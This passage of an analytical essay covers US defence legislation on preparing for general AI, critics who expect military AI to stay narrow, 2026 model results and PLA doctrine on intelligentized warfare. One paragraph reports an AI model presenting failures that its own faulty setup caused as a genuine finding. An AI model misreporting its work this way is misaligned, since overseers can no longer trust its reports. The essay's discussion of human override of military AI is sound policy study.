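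The commission described general AI as at least equal to people in every cognitive domain, and added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This standard is closer to superintelligence than to ordinary definitions, which refer to "most intellectual tasks". A machine could run a military campaign well and still not meet it if one human chemist were better at chemistry.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is also loose. The wartime government could gather the leading physicists under its control, and a test explosion would show whether they had succeeded. In 2024 private companies employed most of the leading AI researchers and owned the computers, and no single test could have shown that the project was finished.

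Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission uses the Energy Department's laboratories to speed up scientific research with AI, and general AI is not its stated goal. The commission's idea came back to Congress in June 2026, but only as a proposal for a study.

### What section 1535 requires

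Congress did act on the more modest idea that the Pentagon should prepare. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, has the full text.

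The committee's members are very senior. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau also sit on it, as do the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, and the comptroller, who manages the budget. The chief digital and AI officer, whose office is now the Super Intelligence Office, is also a member. The secretary may add people from the services, other parts of the department, and innovation centres that work with companies and universities.

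Surprisingly, Congress did not give a seat to the under secretary for policy, who is among the officials who must approve most new autonomous weapons. The secretary could still add someone from the policy office.

Congress gave the committee six tasks:

- write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" general AI;
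- forecast, over several time horizons, which technologies could lead to general AI;
- assess where rivals are heading with AI in their technology, operations and doctrine, including any pursuit of general AI;
- analyse what would happen to military networks, and to the commanders who rely on them, if the department built advanced AI into them;
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI;
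- analyse the threat from rivals' advanced AI, and devise ways to defend against it.

The forecast must cover more than language models. Congress named "world models", which learn how an environment behaves and predict what will happen next, and neuromorphic computing, which borrows from the structure of the brain. It also named agents, cognitive science, new chip designs and the infrastructure that large AI systems need. This breadth helps the forecast avoid the mistake that made DARPA's three waves outdated. The committee does not have to name a year for general AI's arrival.

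Congress asked for the strategy to include ethical, policy and technical limits that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". The committee must also consider how people could override an AI, and how commanders could keep oversight of mission command. Under mission command, a senior officer sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A brigade commander who gives an AI agent this freedom needs to know when it has misinterpreted the aim, and how to stop it. The strategy must also include measurable goals and an estimate of the people, money and infrastructure required.

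Section 1535 does not define general AI, and it uses section 238's broad definition of "artificial intelligence". The committee's policy, forecast and work on rivals concern "artificial general intelligence", but its adoption strategy concerns "advanced or general purpose" AI. The Pentagon already gives its staff general-purpose language models through GenAI.mil, so the committee could reasonably claim that a strategy for improved chatbots meets the adoption requirement.

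The secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish everything except a classified annex. The committee expires on December 31, 2027.

### What changed from Senator Rounds's bill

The section began as a narrower proposal. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced *S. 2604* on July 31, 2025, to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill's dates matched those in the act, but several other terms differed.

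| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| General AI | Defined, and distinguished from narrow AI | Named but not defined |
| Rivals | Their path "towards the goal" of general AI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of general AI |
| Money | Options such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | An estimate of broad needs |
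| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Technical guardrails too, and human override |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds defined general AI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", in contrast to narrow systems built for specific tasks in defined domains. His definition would have put this distinction into defence law. It would also have caused arguments, because "potential" is vague. A company could claim that its unfinished model had the potential to match people at most tasks, and no test of the current version could disprove it.

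Rounds also assumed that America's rivals were aiming for general AI. The final text directs the committee to examine whether they are, which is wiser given how much experts disagree about Beijing's aims. Other changes made the committee's task more cautious. Rounds wanted it to consider ways to fund general AI, including partnerships with private companies, while the act adds a duty to assess risks and human control.

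Like Rounds, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, wanted the Pentagon to prepare. In August 2025 he offered an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that would have had one Pentagon office lead an initiative on highly advanced AI. The office's staff would have studied AI companies' plans for managing dangerous capabilities and talked to the companies' researchers about the advances they expected. Section 1535 does not require the committee to consult AI companies, although they know the most about models still in development.

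### Whether the committee has met

The Pentagon appears to have said almost nothing in public about the committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign as of June 30, 2026 that the department had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met. No announcement seems to have followed by early December. The committee may exist anyway, because the act does not require the Pentagon to announce it or to tell Congress when it meets.

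On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reports that he wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI and to examine China's security practices. His office published the letter, but no account of a briefing seems to have appeared.

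Basumallik and colleagues have other concerns about the committee. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and its members already have demanding jobs. They might pass the work to subordinates, who would write an acceptable report and leave the hard disagreements for later. Depending on when it started, the committee might hold only three or four meetings before the report was due. It would then have eleven months left with nothing further to deliver, so Basumallik and colleagues urge Congress to use hearings and letters to keep it working.

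### Proposals for the fiscal 2027 act

In March 2026 With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan defence legislation, asked senators to add two more requirements to the next year's act. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military would have to cover Chinese progress towards general AI, and the chief digital and AI officer would have to deal with threats from general AI.

In June Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed a much more detailed plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have amended section 238 to create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. Its staff would run war games on general AI and write plans for a crisis, including plans for working with AI developers and data-centre owners. Within a year of enactment, the officer would have to work out how to build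 the initiative's findings into the military's contingency and campaign plans. A separate team would track Chinese programmes, and all generals and admirals would take a course on AI.

Harrigan's initiative would also identify AI systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security, and study the Energy Department's rules on nuclear secrets as a model for protecting them. It would assess the value of a secure, Pentagon-led project to build general AI. This was a weaker version of the 2024 commission's call for a race, since it only asked officials to study such a project's size, staffing, security and chain of command.

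His definition of general AI also differs from Rounds's. It requires a system to match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains. Most of his examples are dangerous, including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. A system that wrote superb history but was useless in all of these areas would be hard to call general AI under this definition. This emphasis makes sense for a defence department, which has more reason to care whether a machine can help someone build a weapon than whether it can think like an educated adult.

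The House adopted a Harrigan amendment on the subject by voice vote, in a large package with many unrelated measures. The one-line summary in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* mentions tracking China's AI capabilities and preparing to counter hostile AI, but not general AI. The voice vote shows that nobody objected strongly enough to force a separate vote, but it is poor evidence that most members had thought about general AI.

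House and Senate negotiators released an agreed text on December 8, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Harrigan had written his section for Title II, on research and testing. No section heading in that title of the agreed bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), mentions general AI, and the only one that names AI concerns a trial of data-security software. Harrigan's plan may still be in the bill, because negotiators often move provisions and section 1535 came under Title XV.

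### Planning without an agreed test

Critics object that a committee cannot plan for general AI without an agreed way to recognise it. *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, a summary of the arguments by the news aggregator Improve the News, includes the complaint that general AI is undefined and that the committee will distract the Pentagon from AI it could use now.

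The objection matters in practice. The Army's representative could tell the committee that general AI was fifteen years away, meaning a machine that could also do physical work. The research under secretary could reply that it had arrived last spring, meaning a model that beat most graduates at written tasks. The comptroller would then be unable to budget for general AI, and no one could say when the new policy should take effect.

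Supporters can reply that planners need agreed warning signs more than an agreed definition. Health officials don't know what the next new strain of influenza will be, but they decide in advance what to do if it spreads easily or kills many of those it infects. Harrigan's text would similarly have the Pentagon define "tiers" of general AI, based on abilities such as advanced hacking, deception and weapons research, and use them to guide intelligence gathering and purchasing. The department could require a new safety review when a model reached one tier, and tighter protection against theft when it reached the next.

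This reply is convincing on preparation, and it also covers the dangers on Mitre and Predd's list that could arrive before general AI. But it works only if someone writes the tiers and tests systems against them, and Section 1535 requires neither. The section starts from AI "more advanced than any existing" system, which lets the committee begin without a definition, but that threshold rises every time a company releases a better model. A system more advanced than any that existed when Congress passed the act could be in ordinary use by the time the committee reports.

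Another part of the same act could supply some of the missing tests. Basumallik and colleagues explain that section 1533 requires a separate team to create, by June 2027, a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models. But the team must sort models by the risk of their intended use, and the requirement to assess "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year. The requirement also excludes systems still in research or testing, where a leap in ability would probably appear first. Those assessments must be finished by January 1, 2028, the day after the committee on general AI expires.

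## The case that military AI will stay narrow

Some scholars of war think strategists should not plan around general AI. They doubt that machines can reach it, or they think command depends on abilities that machines cannot learn from data. In their view, armies waste time writing doctrine for a machine commander and should instead learn to use AI that does limited jobs and sometimes makes strange mistakes. Some of these scholars work in Britain and Canada, but American plans are among those they criticize most.

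Those who expect military AI to stay narrow can point to the poor record of predictions about AI. Lindsay (2023) jokes that war at machine speed is always ten years away, and recalls that excitement about AI has often given way to an "AI winter", in which research stalls. Over the same decades, armed forces came to depend more on information systems, yet they had more trouble coordinating and grew more frustrated in long wars.

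### The assumption that machines can reproduce intelligence

An article in Military Strategy Magazine from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4 goes furthest. It argues that strategists have an "unspoken assumption" that machines can reproduce what brains do, and considers what would follow if they can't.

The author argues that strategists make this assumption whenever they plan for forces that need AI to keep improving. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that about a third of advanced militaries would be robotic within 10 to 15 years. Japan announced that it would replace its attack and observation helicopters with uncrewed systems, which would need 1,000 fewer people. But such plans require less of AI than the author supposes. A drone can replace a scout helicopter if it finds the enemy and sends back pictures, even if nothing in it resembles a pilot's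 intelligence. The author anticipates this objection and calls it an evasion, arguing that engineering that only works around a lack of intelligence would never overcome today's failures.

The article traces the assumption to a comparison between brains and artificial neural networks. Neurons signal to one another through connections of varying strength. An artificial network represents those strengths as numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until the network gives the right output. If arithmetic can describe a brain's signals, people may conclude that a computer doing the arithmetic would be intelligent. This history may be right, but an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. Early aircraft designers studied birds, for example, but aircraft fly without flapping. Watching the programs improve has also given strategists a reason for confidence that does not depend on the comparison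 with brains.

To show that the assumption could be false, the author cites the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, who argued in 2021 that computation alone can never produce understanding. Bishop draws on John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to match incoming Chinese symbols with symbols to send out. The replies are so good that people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. But the person understands none of the messages, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program understands nothing either.

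Philosophers have argued about the Chinese room ever since. Some reply that the person and the rule book together understand Chinese, even if the person alone does not. A general could reply that the room's answers are excellent, so a headquarters that used it to translate intercepted orders would get good translations. Searle's argument is about whether a machine has a mind, and it does not show any limit on what a machine can do.

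Bishop therefore also needs the premise that machines without understanding will always make absurd mistakes and will never carry knowledge smoothly from one field to another. The article has good examples of such mistakes. A vision program classified an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. Marines got past a DARPA system for detecting people by doing somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes. Unlike Searle's claim, this premise is testable, so the performance of new models can count against it. The frequency of the mistakes also matters, since human sentries make absurd ones too.

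The argument's last step is that a false assumption would distort planning, because militaries would base force structures and doctrine on abilities that never arrive. In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman (2022) argues that the National Security Commission's work had a similar problem, because it treated every known limit of AI as a reason to invest more. But, as advocates of early preparation warn, wrongly assuming that AI will stay narrow could also do serious harm. The magazine's author is agnostic about Bishop's conclusion and asks only that strategists confront the possibility. This is sensible advice even for an optimist, since Japan, for instance, could keep some helicopters until the drones had passed their trials.

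### Explanation and judgement

*We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) objects that command requires abduction, which means working back from an effect to its most likely cause. The tank-finding program uses induction, which generalises from many cases. An analyst who sees unusual troop movements in satellite pictures and asks which intention would best explain them is reasoning abductively. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues 'Abductive' Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) uses that example to describe American intelligence agencies' search for software that could do the same.

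Hunter and Bowen argue that war requires abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, and that neither can substitute for the other. In their view, more data and computing power would therefore not produce a machine commander. They apply this to tactics as well as strategy. In an interview with the podcast Angry Planet, they treated the choice of targets as a command decision too.

Hunter and Bowen also cite a mathematical proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain a general-purpose computer, which means that no procedure can work out the winner from every possible position. They regard this problem, called undecidability, as the biggest hurdle for AI in war. But no human commander is known to be able to solve undecidable problems either, so the proof is not a reason to prefer a person to an AI.

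Lieutenant General Mike Groen, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took the opposite view in an interview with Breaking Defense (2021). The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote of *coup d'oeil*, the glance with which a gifted commander grasps a battle. Groen thought this ability came from knowing both sides' capabilities and simulating what would happen "if I move left" or right, and he thought AI could help with all of it. But a simulation needs a model of the enemy, and finding the right one would be the hard part for Hunter and Bowen.

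Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, offer a less sweeping objection. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information available. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter, and in the same way they expect cheap prediction to make judgement more valuable. They sort military work by how much data it offers and how hard the judgement is:

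| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Logistics and administration: machines have the advantage | Targeting: automation risks hitting the wrong people |
| **Difficult judgement** | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022) explains that commercial AI does well where data is good and goals are clear, and that war may offer neither. This view still has support in the US Army. The foreword to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), published by the Army War College Press, warns against expecting an advantage from "replacing military judgment with faster computation".

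### Deciding whether to retreat

Suppose a brigade holds a town with a river behind it and only one bridge. Overnight the enemy's guns stop firing, and drones film columns driving north, away from the town. The commander has until dusk to decide whether to withdraw across the bridge.

A program trained on past battles could estimate how often this pattern came before an enemy retreat. Abductive reasoning would start with what is odd about this case and look for explanations. The enemy may be retreating, short of shells, or heading north to cross the river and seize the bridge from behind. If one drone also filmed trucks carrying pontoons, a river crossing would explain more of the evidence than a retreat would. But the trucks may also be a deception, sent north so that the drone would film them.

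Suppose the staff and its software predict a 30 per cent chance of encirclement. The commander still has to weigh the outcomes. Let *T* be the loss from giving up the town, and *B* the loss if both the brigade and the town fall. If *p* is the chance of encirclement, the average loss from staying is *p* × *B*, while the loss from withdrawing is certain to be *T*. Withdrawal is therefore better when *p* is greater than *T*/*B*.

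With *B* at 100 and *T* at 20, the brigade should leave if the risk is above 20 per cent. The predicted risk is higher than that, so it should leave now. But thousands of civilians may face occupation if it goes, or the government may need the town for peace talks. If those considerations raise *T* to 40, the brigade should leave only if the risk is above 40 per cent, so it should stay even though the predicted risk is the same.

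In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, choosing between 20 and 40 is the judgement. A better model could make the 30 per cent estimate more accurate, but drone footage does not contain the value of *T*. A language model might estimate *T* by predicting what a minister would say, and Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can take over where people can specify their judgement in advance. Even then, the values would be the minister's, and someone would have to decide whether to authorise the machine to act on them.

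### The models of 2026

AI has advanced a great deal since these critics wrote. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem about networks that dates from the 1970s, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it can also fill in tax forms, design circuit boards and write software.

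The ARC-AGI-3 test bears more directly on Hunter and Bowen's argument. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that leading models scored under 1 per cent when it launched the test in March. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 per cent in November, a result Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9 per cent with a setup that preserves more of the model's reasoning between moves.

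ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and planned with them. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer moves than the median human tester. Working out a hidden rule from its effects is very close to abduction. Even if the model is still inductive because it learned from data, as Hunter and Bowen could reply, inductive training has produced a system that can find explanations, which they thought it could not do.

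Results from office work are less impressive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

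One mistake from Epoch's October round fits Hunter and Bowen's argument. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra had the evidence that its own setup had caused these failures, but it presented them as an important finding about the models. A military system could make the same error by reporting that the enemy had left when jamming had cut off its drone feeds.

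Epoch's test is hard to pass. A model has to meet every criterion. Epoch also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. The tasks come from one research organisation and have little in common with military command. Still, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, as one would expect from Goldfarb and Lindsay's table.

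Other observers also find the models broad but uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual work on a computer. It excludes dealing with other people and the physical world, which take up much of a commander's day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing sceptic, accepts that Astra seems to be a genuine advance but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

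### Which objections survive

The prediction that AI would stay narrow because it could not move between fields was wrong. One model now does advanced mathematics, learns unfamiliar games and uses office software, though unevenly. Hunter and Bowen's remark that no known research could lead to general AI is very hard to defend. Their strict separation of induction from abduction is also very hard to defend, although Astra's bad experiment shows that a model can still explain its evidence poorly.

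It is still unclear whether AI will always make egregious errors, as Bishop forecasts. Mollick finds that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. An army would benefit from fewer simple errors, but a staff officer will catch an apple labelled as an iPod more easily than a plausible misreading of the enemy.

None of the new results addresses the objection about war's data. A computer can check a proof, and a puzzle game shows whether the player has won, so a model can practise on both and learn from its failures. Nobody can refight a campaign to see whether an earlier retreat would have saved the army. Wars between major powers are also rare, and their weapons change from one to the next. Civilian data is a poor substitute. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* gives the example of Tesla's records of people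 driving cars, which are no guide to soldiers driving tanks in battle.

An enemy also tries to mislead. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an opponent facing good predictions to change the problem or poison the data, whereas ARC-AGI-3 games do not change their rules because a player has understood them. In 2020 a program beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. Hunter and Bowen, citing Goldfarb and Lindsay's later work, note that a simpler threat could still fool the program because it had adapted to complex ones.

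Scarce data and deception hamper human commanders too. The brigade commander may have fought only a few battles, and the pontoon trucks could also deceive him or her. To show that people should make such decisions, the critics would need evidence that people do better than machines with the same poor information. Neither the puzzle games nor Epoch's office tasks measures that.

A general AI would also face these difficulties. It would have to assess a deceptive enemy from little data, and somebody would still have to decide what the town was worth. The surviving objections therefore give little reason to expect AI to stay narrow, though they are good grounds for doubting that general AI would make war quick or predictable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to target the human judgement behind the machines, through disinformation and attempts to split alliances, and think wars could become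 longer and less decisive as a result.

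## Chinese doctrine on intelligentized warfare

The PLA expects intelligentized warfare to be the next form of war, but its official texts do not specify how capable the machines must be or whether they need general AI. Most Chinese military authors imagine commanders sharing the work with fairly specialised software. A minority expect machines to do things that would require general AI.

### Each age and its form of war

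PLA theorists believe that each age has a form of war that suits its technology. The first form used cold weapons, such as swords and spears, and the second used hot weapons, meaning firearms. Mechanised warfare added tanks, warships and aircraft, and informatized warfare added sensors, networks and precision weapons. According to Hsieh You-lin (2020), writing in a Taiwanese air force journal, the PLA regards intelligentized warfare as the fifth form.

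Chinese theorists explain the shift from one form of warfare to the next in different ways, according to Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, which was written for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies and draws on *PLA Daily* and similar publications. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defence University explain it through inventions. Gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, the steam engine led to mechanised war, and they expect AI to cause an equally large revolution. Li Minghai, of the same university, explains it through the economy. On this view, people fought with spears when they made things by hand and with tanks when they worked in factories, and an economy in which AI does the brain's calculating will fight intelligentized wars.

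The history does not establish that the next stage is inevitable, though this theory makes it seem so. Li Minghai, for instance, puts firearms in the industrial age, although armies used guns for centuries before there were factories. Theorists can choose, to some extent, where one stage ends and the next begins, and a pattern in past inventions is not evidence of what AI will be able to do.

Chinese strategists also disagree about how much intelligentized warfare will differ from informatized warfare. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA Army Infantry College, call it the highest form of informatized warfare, while Li Shijiang's group expects a revolution. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, takes a middle position, arguing that intelligentized wars will still be informatized because AI is a kind of information technology, but that AI could change war as much as nuclear weapons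 did if it develops far enough.

Iida traces the disagreement over forms of war to different forecasts about AI. Authors who expect machines to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon foresee a completely different kind of war, while those who expect AI to remain an assistant foresee gradual change. The disagreement is therefore partly about general AI, even among authors who never use the term.

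Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian scholars in Beijing, make a detailed case for gradual change. They describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. In their account, it improves individual weapons, makes drones cheaper, speeds up decisions, and lets forces below the strategic level form flexible networks without a fixed centre. They call the result informatized warfare based on intelligent units, and they think it leaves nuclear deterrence intact. The arithmetic inside a neural network does follow explicit rules, but little can be inferred from this about what the network can do, so their conclusion depends on how far AI had come in 2020.

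### What the official texts say

Xi Jinping made the idea official in October 2017, when he told the Communist Party's national congress that the PLA should speed up "military intelligentization". The July 2019 defence white paper said that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". The previous defence strategy, from 2015, had mentioned only informatization.

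That sentence in the white paper sets no date and no minimum level of AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study (Bresnick, 2024), reports that the PLA has not published guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and finds the official definitions "purposefully vague". This vagueness lets a general call a new drone intelligentized without proving that it meets any standard, and lets the leadership change its mind about AI without withdrawing a doctrine.

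Individual authors have defined intelligentized warfare, but their definitions could fit either an army with many narrow AI programs or an army with one general AI. Li Shijiang's group defines it as war supported primarily by AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai uses a longer definition, which also appears in Pang Hongliang's 2018 book *Intelligentized Warfare*. It describes integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in networks and in people's minds, with intelligent weapons joined through the "Internet of Things".

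China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* compares the August 2020 and 2017 editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, the National Defence University's textbook. In a postscript to the 2020 edition, the editors say they revised the book partly because the form of war was shifting from informatized to intelligentized. They added intelligentized equipment to the navy chapter's aims, and the new chapter on logistics calls for unmanned and intelligentized support.

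But the new section on the character of war is about "informationized local wars" ("informationized" is another translation of "informatized"). It describes these wars as showing more and more intelligentized features. So in 2020 the PLA taught its senior officers that they would fight an informatized war in which AI was increasingly important. The name of the textbook's main operational concept, "multi-domain integrated joint operations", doesn't include AI either. The concept means closely coordinating forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in networks.

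*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) offers a much bolder reading, in which the textbook makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and treats general AI as an extension of it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the section of the textbook that still places AI under informatized war. For the second, Mayer cites a Chinese article from 2024, which cannot show what the textbook meant four years earlier.

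The PLA works on mechanisation, informatization and intelligentization at the same time, as China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 required, rather than finishing one stage before starting the next. A single destroyer can have a mechanised hull and engines, an informatized data link, and intelligentized software that sorts radar contacts.

### Machines at the front and a "brain" behind them

Unmanned forces are the most concrete part of the idea. Li Fenglei, of a state missile company, expects "machine-led warfare", in which machines fight while people set strategy and run campaigns from the rear. Other authors are especially interested in swarms of dozens to thousands of cheap drones. A swarm can carry on after losing some of its drones, and the enemy may spend an expensive missile on each one it destroys. One author in *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, predicts wars of attrition between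 swarms.

A 2021 essay in PLA Daily uses the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh to argue that unmanned and counter-unmanned combat develop together. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defences and ground troops with reconnaissance, strike and suicide drones. Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. The essay also argues that the defender has more tools to choose from, because old air defences still work against drones. However, remote pilots can do much of what Azerbaijan's drones did, so the war is better evidence for unmanned combat than for AI.

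These forces need linked command systems to work together. Li Minghai imagines a "cloud brain" that connects scattered units, gathers their information and reorganises the network after a cyberattack. Dong Jianmin, writing in *China National Defense Daily*, thinks the old vertical chain of command would fail in such a war, because people cannot absorb so much changing information in time. Chinese authors therefore write a great deal about the technical foundations, which they usually list as data, algorithms and computing power.

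### Hybrid intelligence

Most PLA authors want commanders and AI to decide together as one system, which analysts call hybrid intelligence, rather than have the cloud brain command alone. Xu Chunlei and colleagues write that the command system, which in informatized warfare is an external tool for collecting and passing on information, becomes an extension of the commander's brain in intelligentized warfare, and the two form a "command brain".

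Li Minghai would combine people and machines because they are good at different things. He credits people with creativity, flexibility and initiative, and machines with speed, precision and freedom from fatigue. People would make the decisions that call for artistry, and machines would process the data. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao go further and expect the machine to change from a servant into a partner.

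Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top research institute for military theory, divide work between people and AI by level of command. They would let AI command air defence, missile defence and network defence, because people react too slowly. They would also give AI parts of campaign planning, such as choosing targets and allocating resources. People would keep control of when a war starts and ends and of weapons that cause mass casualties, and would directly command small, politically sensitive actions.

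Hybrid intelligence lets the PLA plan for command that needs general abilities without waiting for general AI, because people supply those abilities. It also suits the Party, which intends to keep control of command. But Chinese authors have not agreed on how to divide the work between people and machines, or even on a name for joint decision-making, for which Iida found three competing Chinese terms.

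Li Minghai also suggests that, after the hybrid stage, further advances in neural networks might let AI deepen its self-awareness and make strategic decisions without human involvement. On the scale from weak to strong to super AI, such a system would be at least strong AI. The defence experts in Bresnick's study classed the AI of 2020 to 2022 as weak, meaning fit for specific tasks with clear limits.

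### Supremacy of intelligence

In informatized warfare, each side seeks information superiority, which means collecting and sharing information while denying it to the enemy. PLA authors expect "supremacy of intelligence" (*zhizhiquan*, 制智权) to replace information superiority. Intelligence here means the ability to think, not spying.

Ren and Jing expect "intelligence superiority" to bring advantages in both decisions and actions. Suppose two sides have equally good satellite pictures of the same harbour, so neither has information superiority. If one side's software detects within a minute that the tankers are leaving in an unusual order, and its commander moves first, that side has intelligence superiority in the PLA's sense.

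A side can also gain supremacy by impairing the enemy's thinking. Its hackers might feed false data to the enemy's software, which would then produce a wrong assessment of the harbour. Chinese authors also want to influence commanders and the public directly, in what they call the cognitive domain, and some hope to win without fighting.

Chinese writers' ideas about controlling an enemy's weapons and minds range from practical to fanciful. One author cites as an early example a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take over six of the 13 drones. Others write about using electrical signals to inject thoughts into an enemy's brain. One scholar, citing unnamed media reports, claimed that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender.

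### One strike in two command systems

The difference between the two forms of war is easier to see in a single strike. Suppose an enemy hides a missile launcher in a wooded valley and moves it every few hours.

In an informatized system, a satellite photographs a valley and sends the picture to a command post. An analyst recognises a launcher in it, and a colleague checks the picture against intercepted radio signals. Staff officers use a shared screen to see which units are in range, then recommend a rocket battery. The commander approves, the order goes out over a data link, and the battery fires. A drone then films the site so an analyst can judge the damage. Computers carry the information at every step, but people interpret it. If the launcher moves while the officers are talking, they have to start again.

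In an intelligentized system, a swarm searches the valley without waiting for a satellite. One drone recognises the launcher and calls others to view it from different angles. The command software combines their pictures with the radio signals, compares possible attacks and recommends one. The commander approves it, or has already allowed the software to approve strikes of this kind. Some drones jam the launcher's radar, others act as decoys, and the rest attack. When the launcher drives off, the drones follow it. Afterwards they check the damage and attack again if necessary.

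In principle, narrow AI could do all of this. The tank-finding program would recognise launchers. Matching weapons to targets is an optimisation problem, and drones can divide roles by following fairly simple rules. The whole operation looks intelligent because many specialised programs pass their results to one another quickly.

The harder questions are whether the enemy parked an old launcher in the valley to draw the swarm away from a real one, and whether the launcher carries nuclear missiles, in which case destroying it could start a much worse war. To answer such questions without people, a system would need to understand deception, politics and the rest of the campaign. Yuan's group would leave these questions to a person, while in Li Minghai's last stage a machine would answer them.

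| Part of the doctrine | What narrow AI could do | What would need something closer to general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned forces | Find targets, fly together, replace lost drones | Handle an unfamiliar situation while cut off from people |
| Linked command systems | Combine sensor data and route around damage | Work out what the enemy is trying to achieve |
| Hybrid intelligence | Suggest options and react quickly | Design a campaign or choose strategy without people |
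| Supremacy of intelligence | Decide faster and corrupt the enemy's data | Outthink the enemy across a whole war |

Large language models don't fit neatly into either category, and they could make hybrid intelligence much more useful well before any machine is ready to take over the commander's role.

### How common these views are

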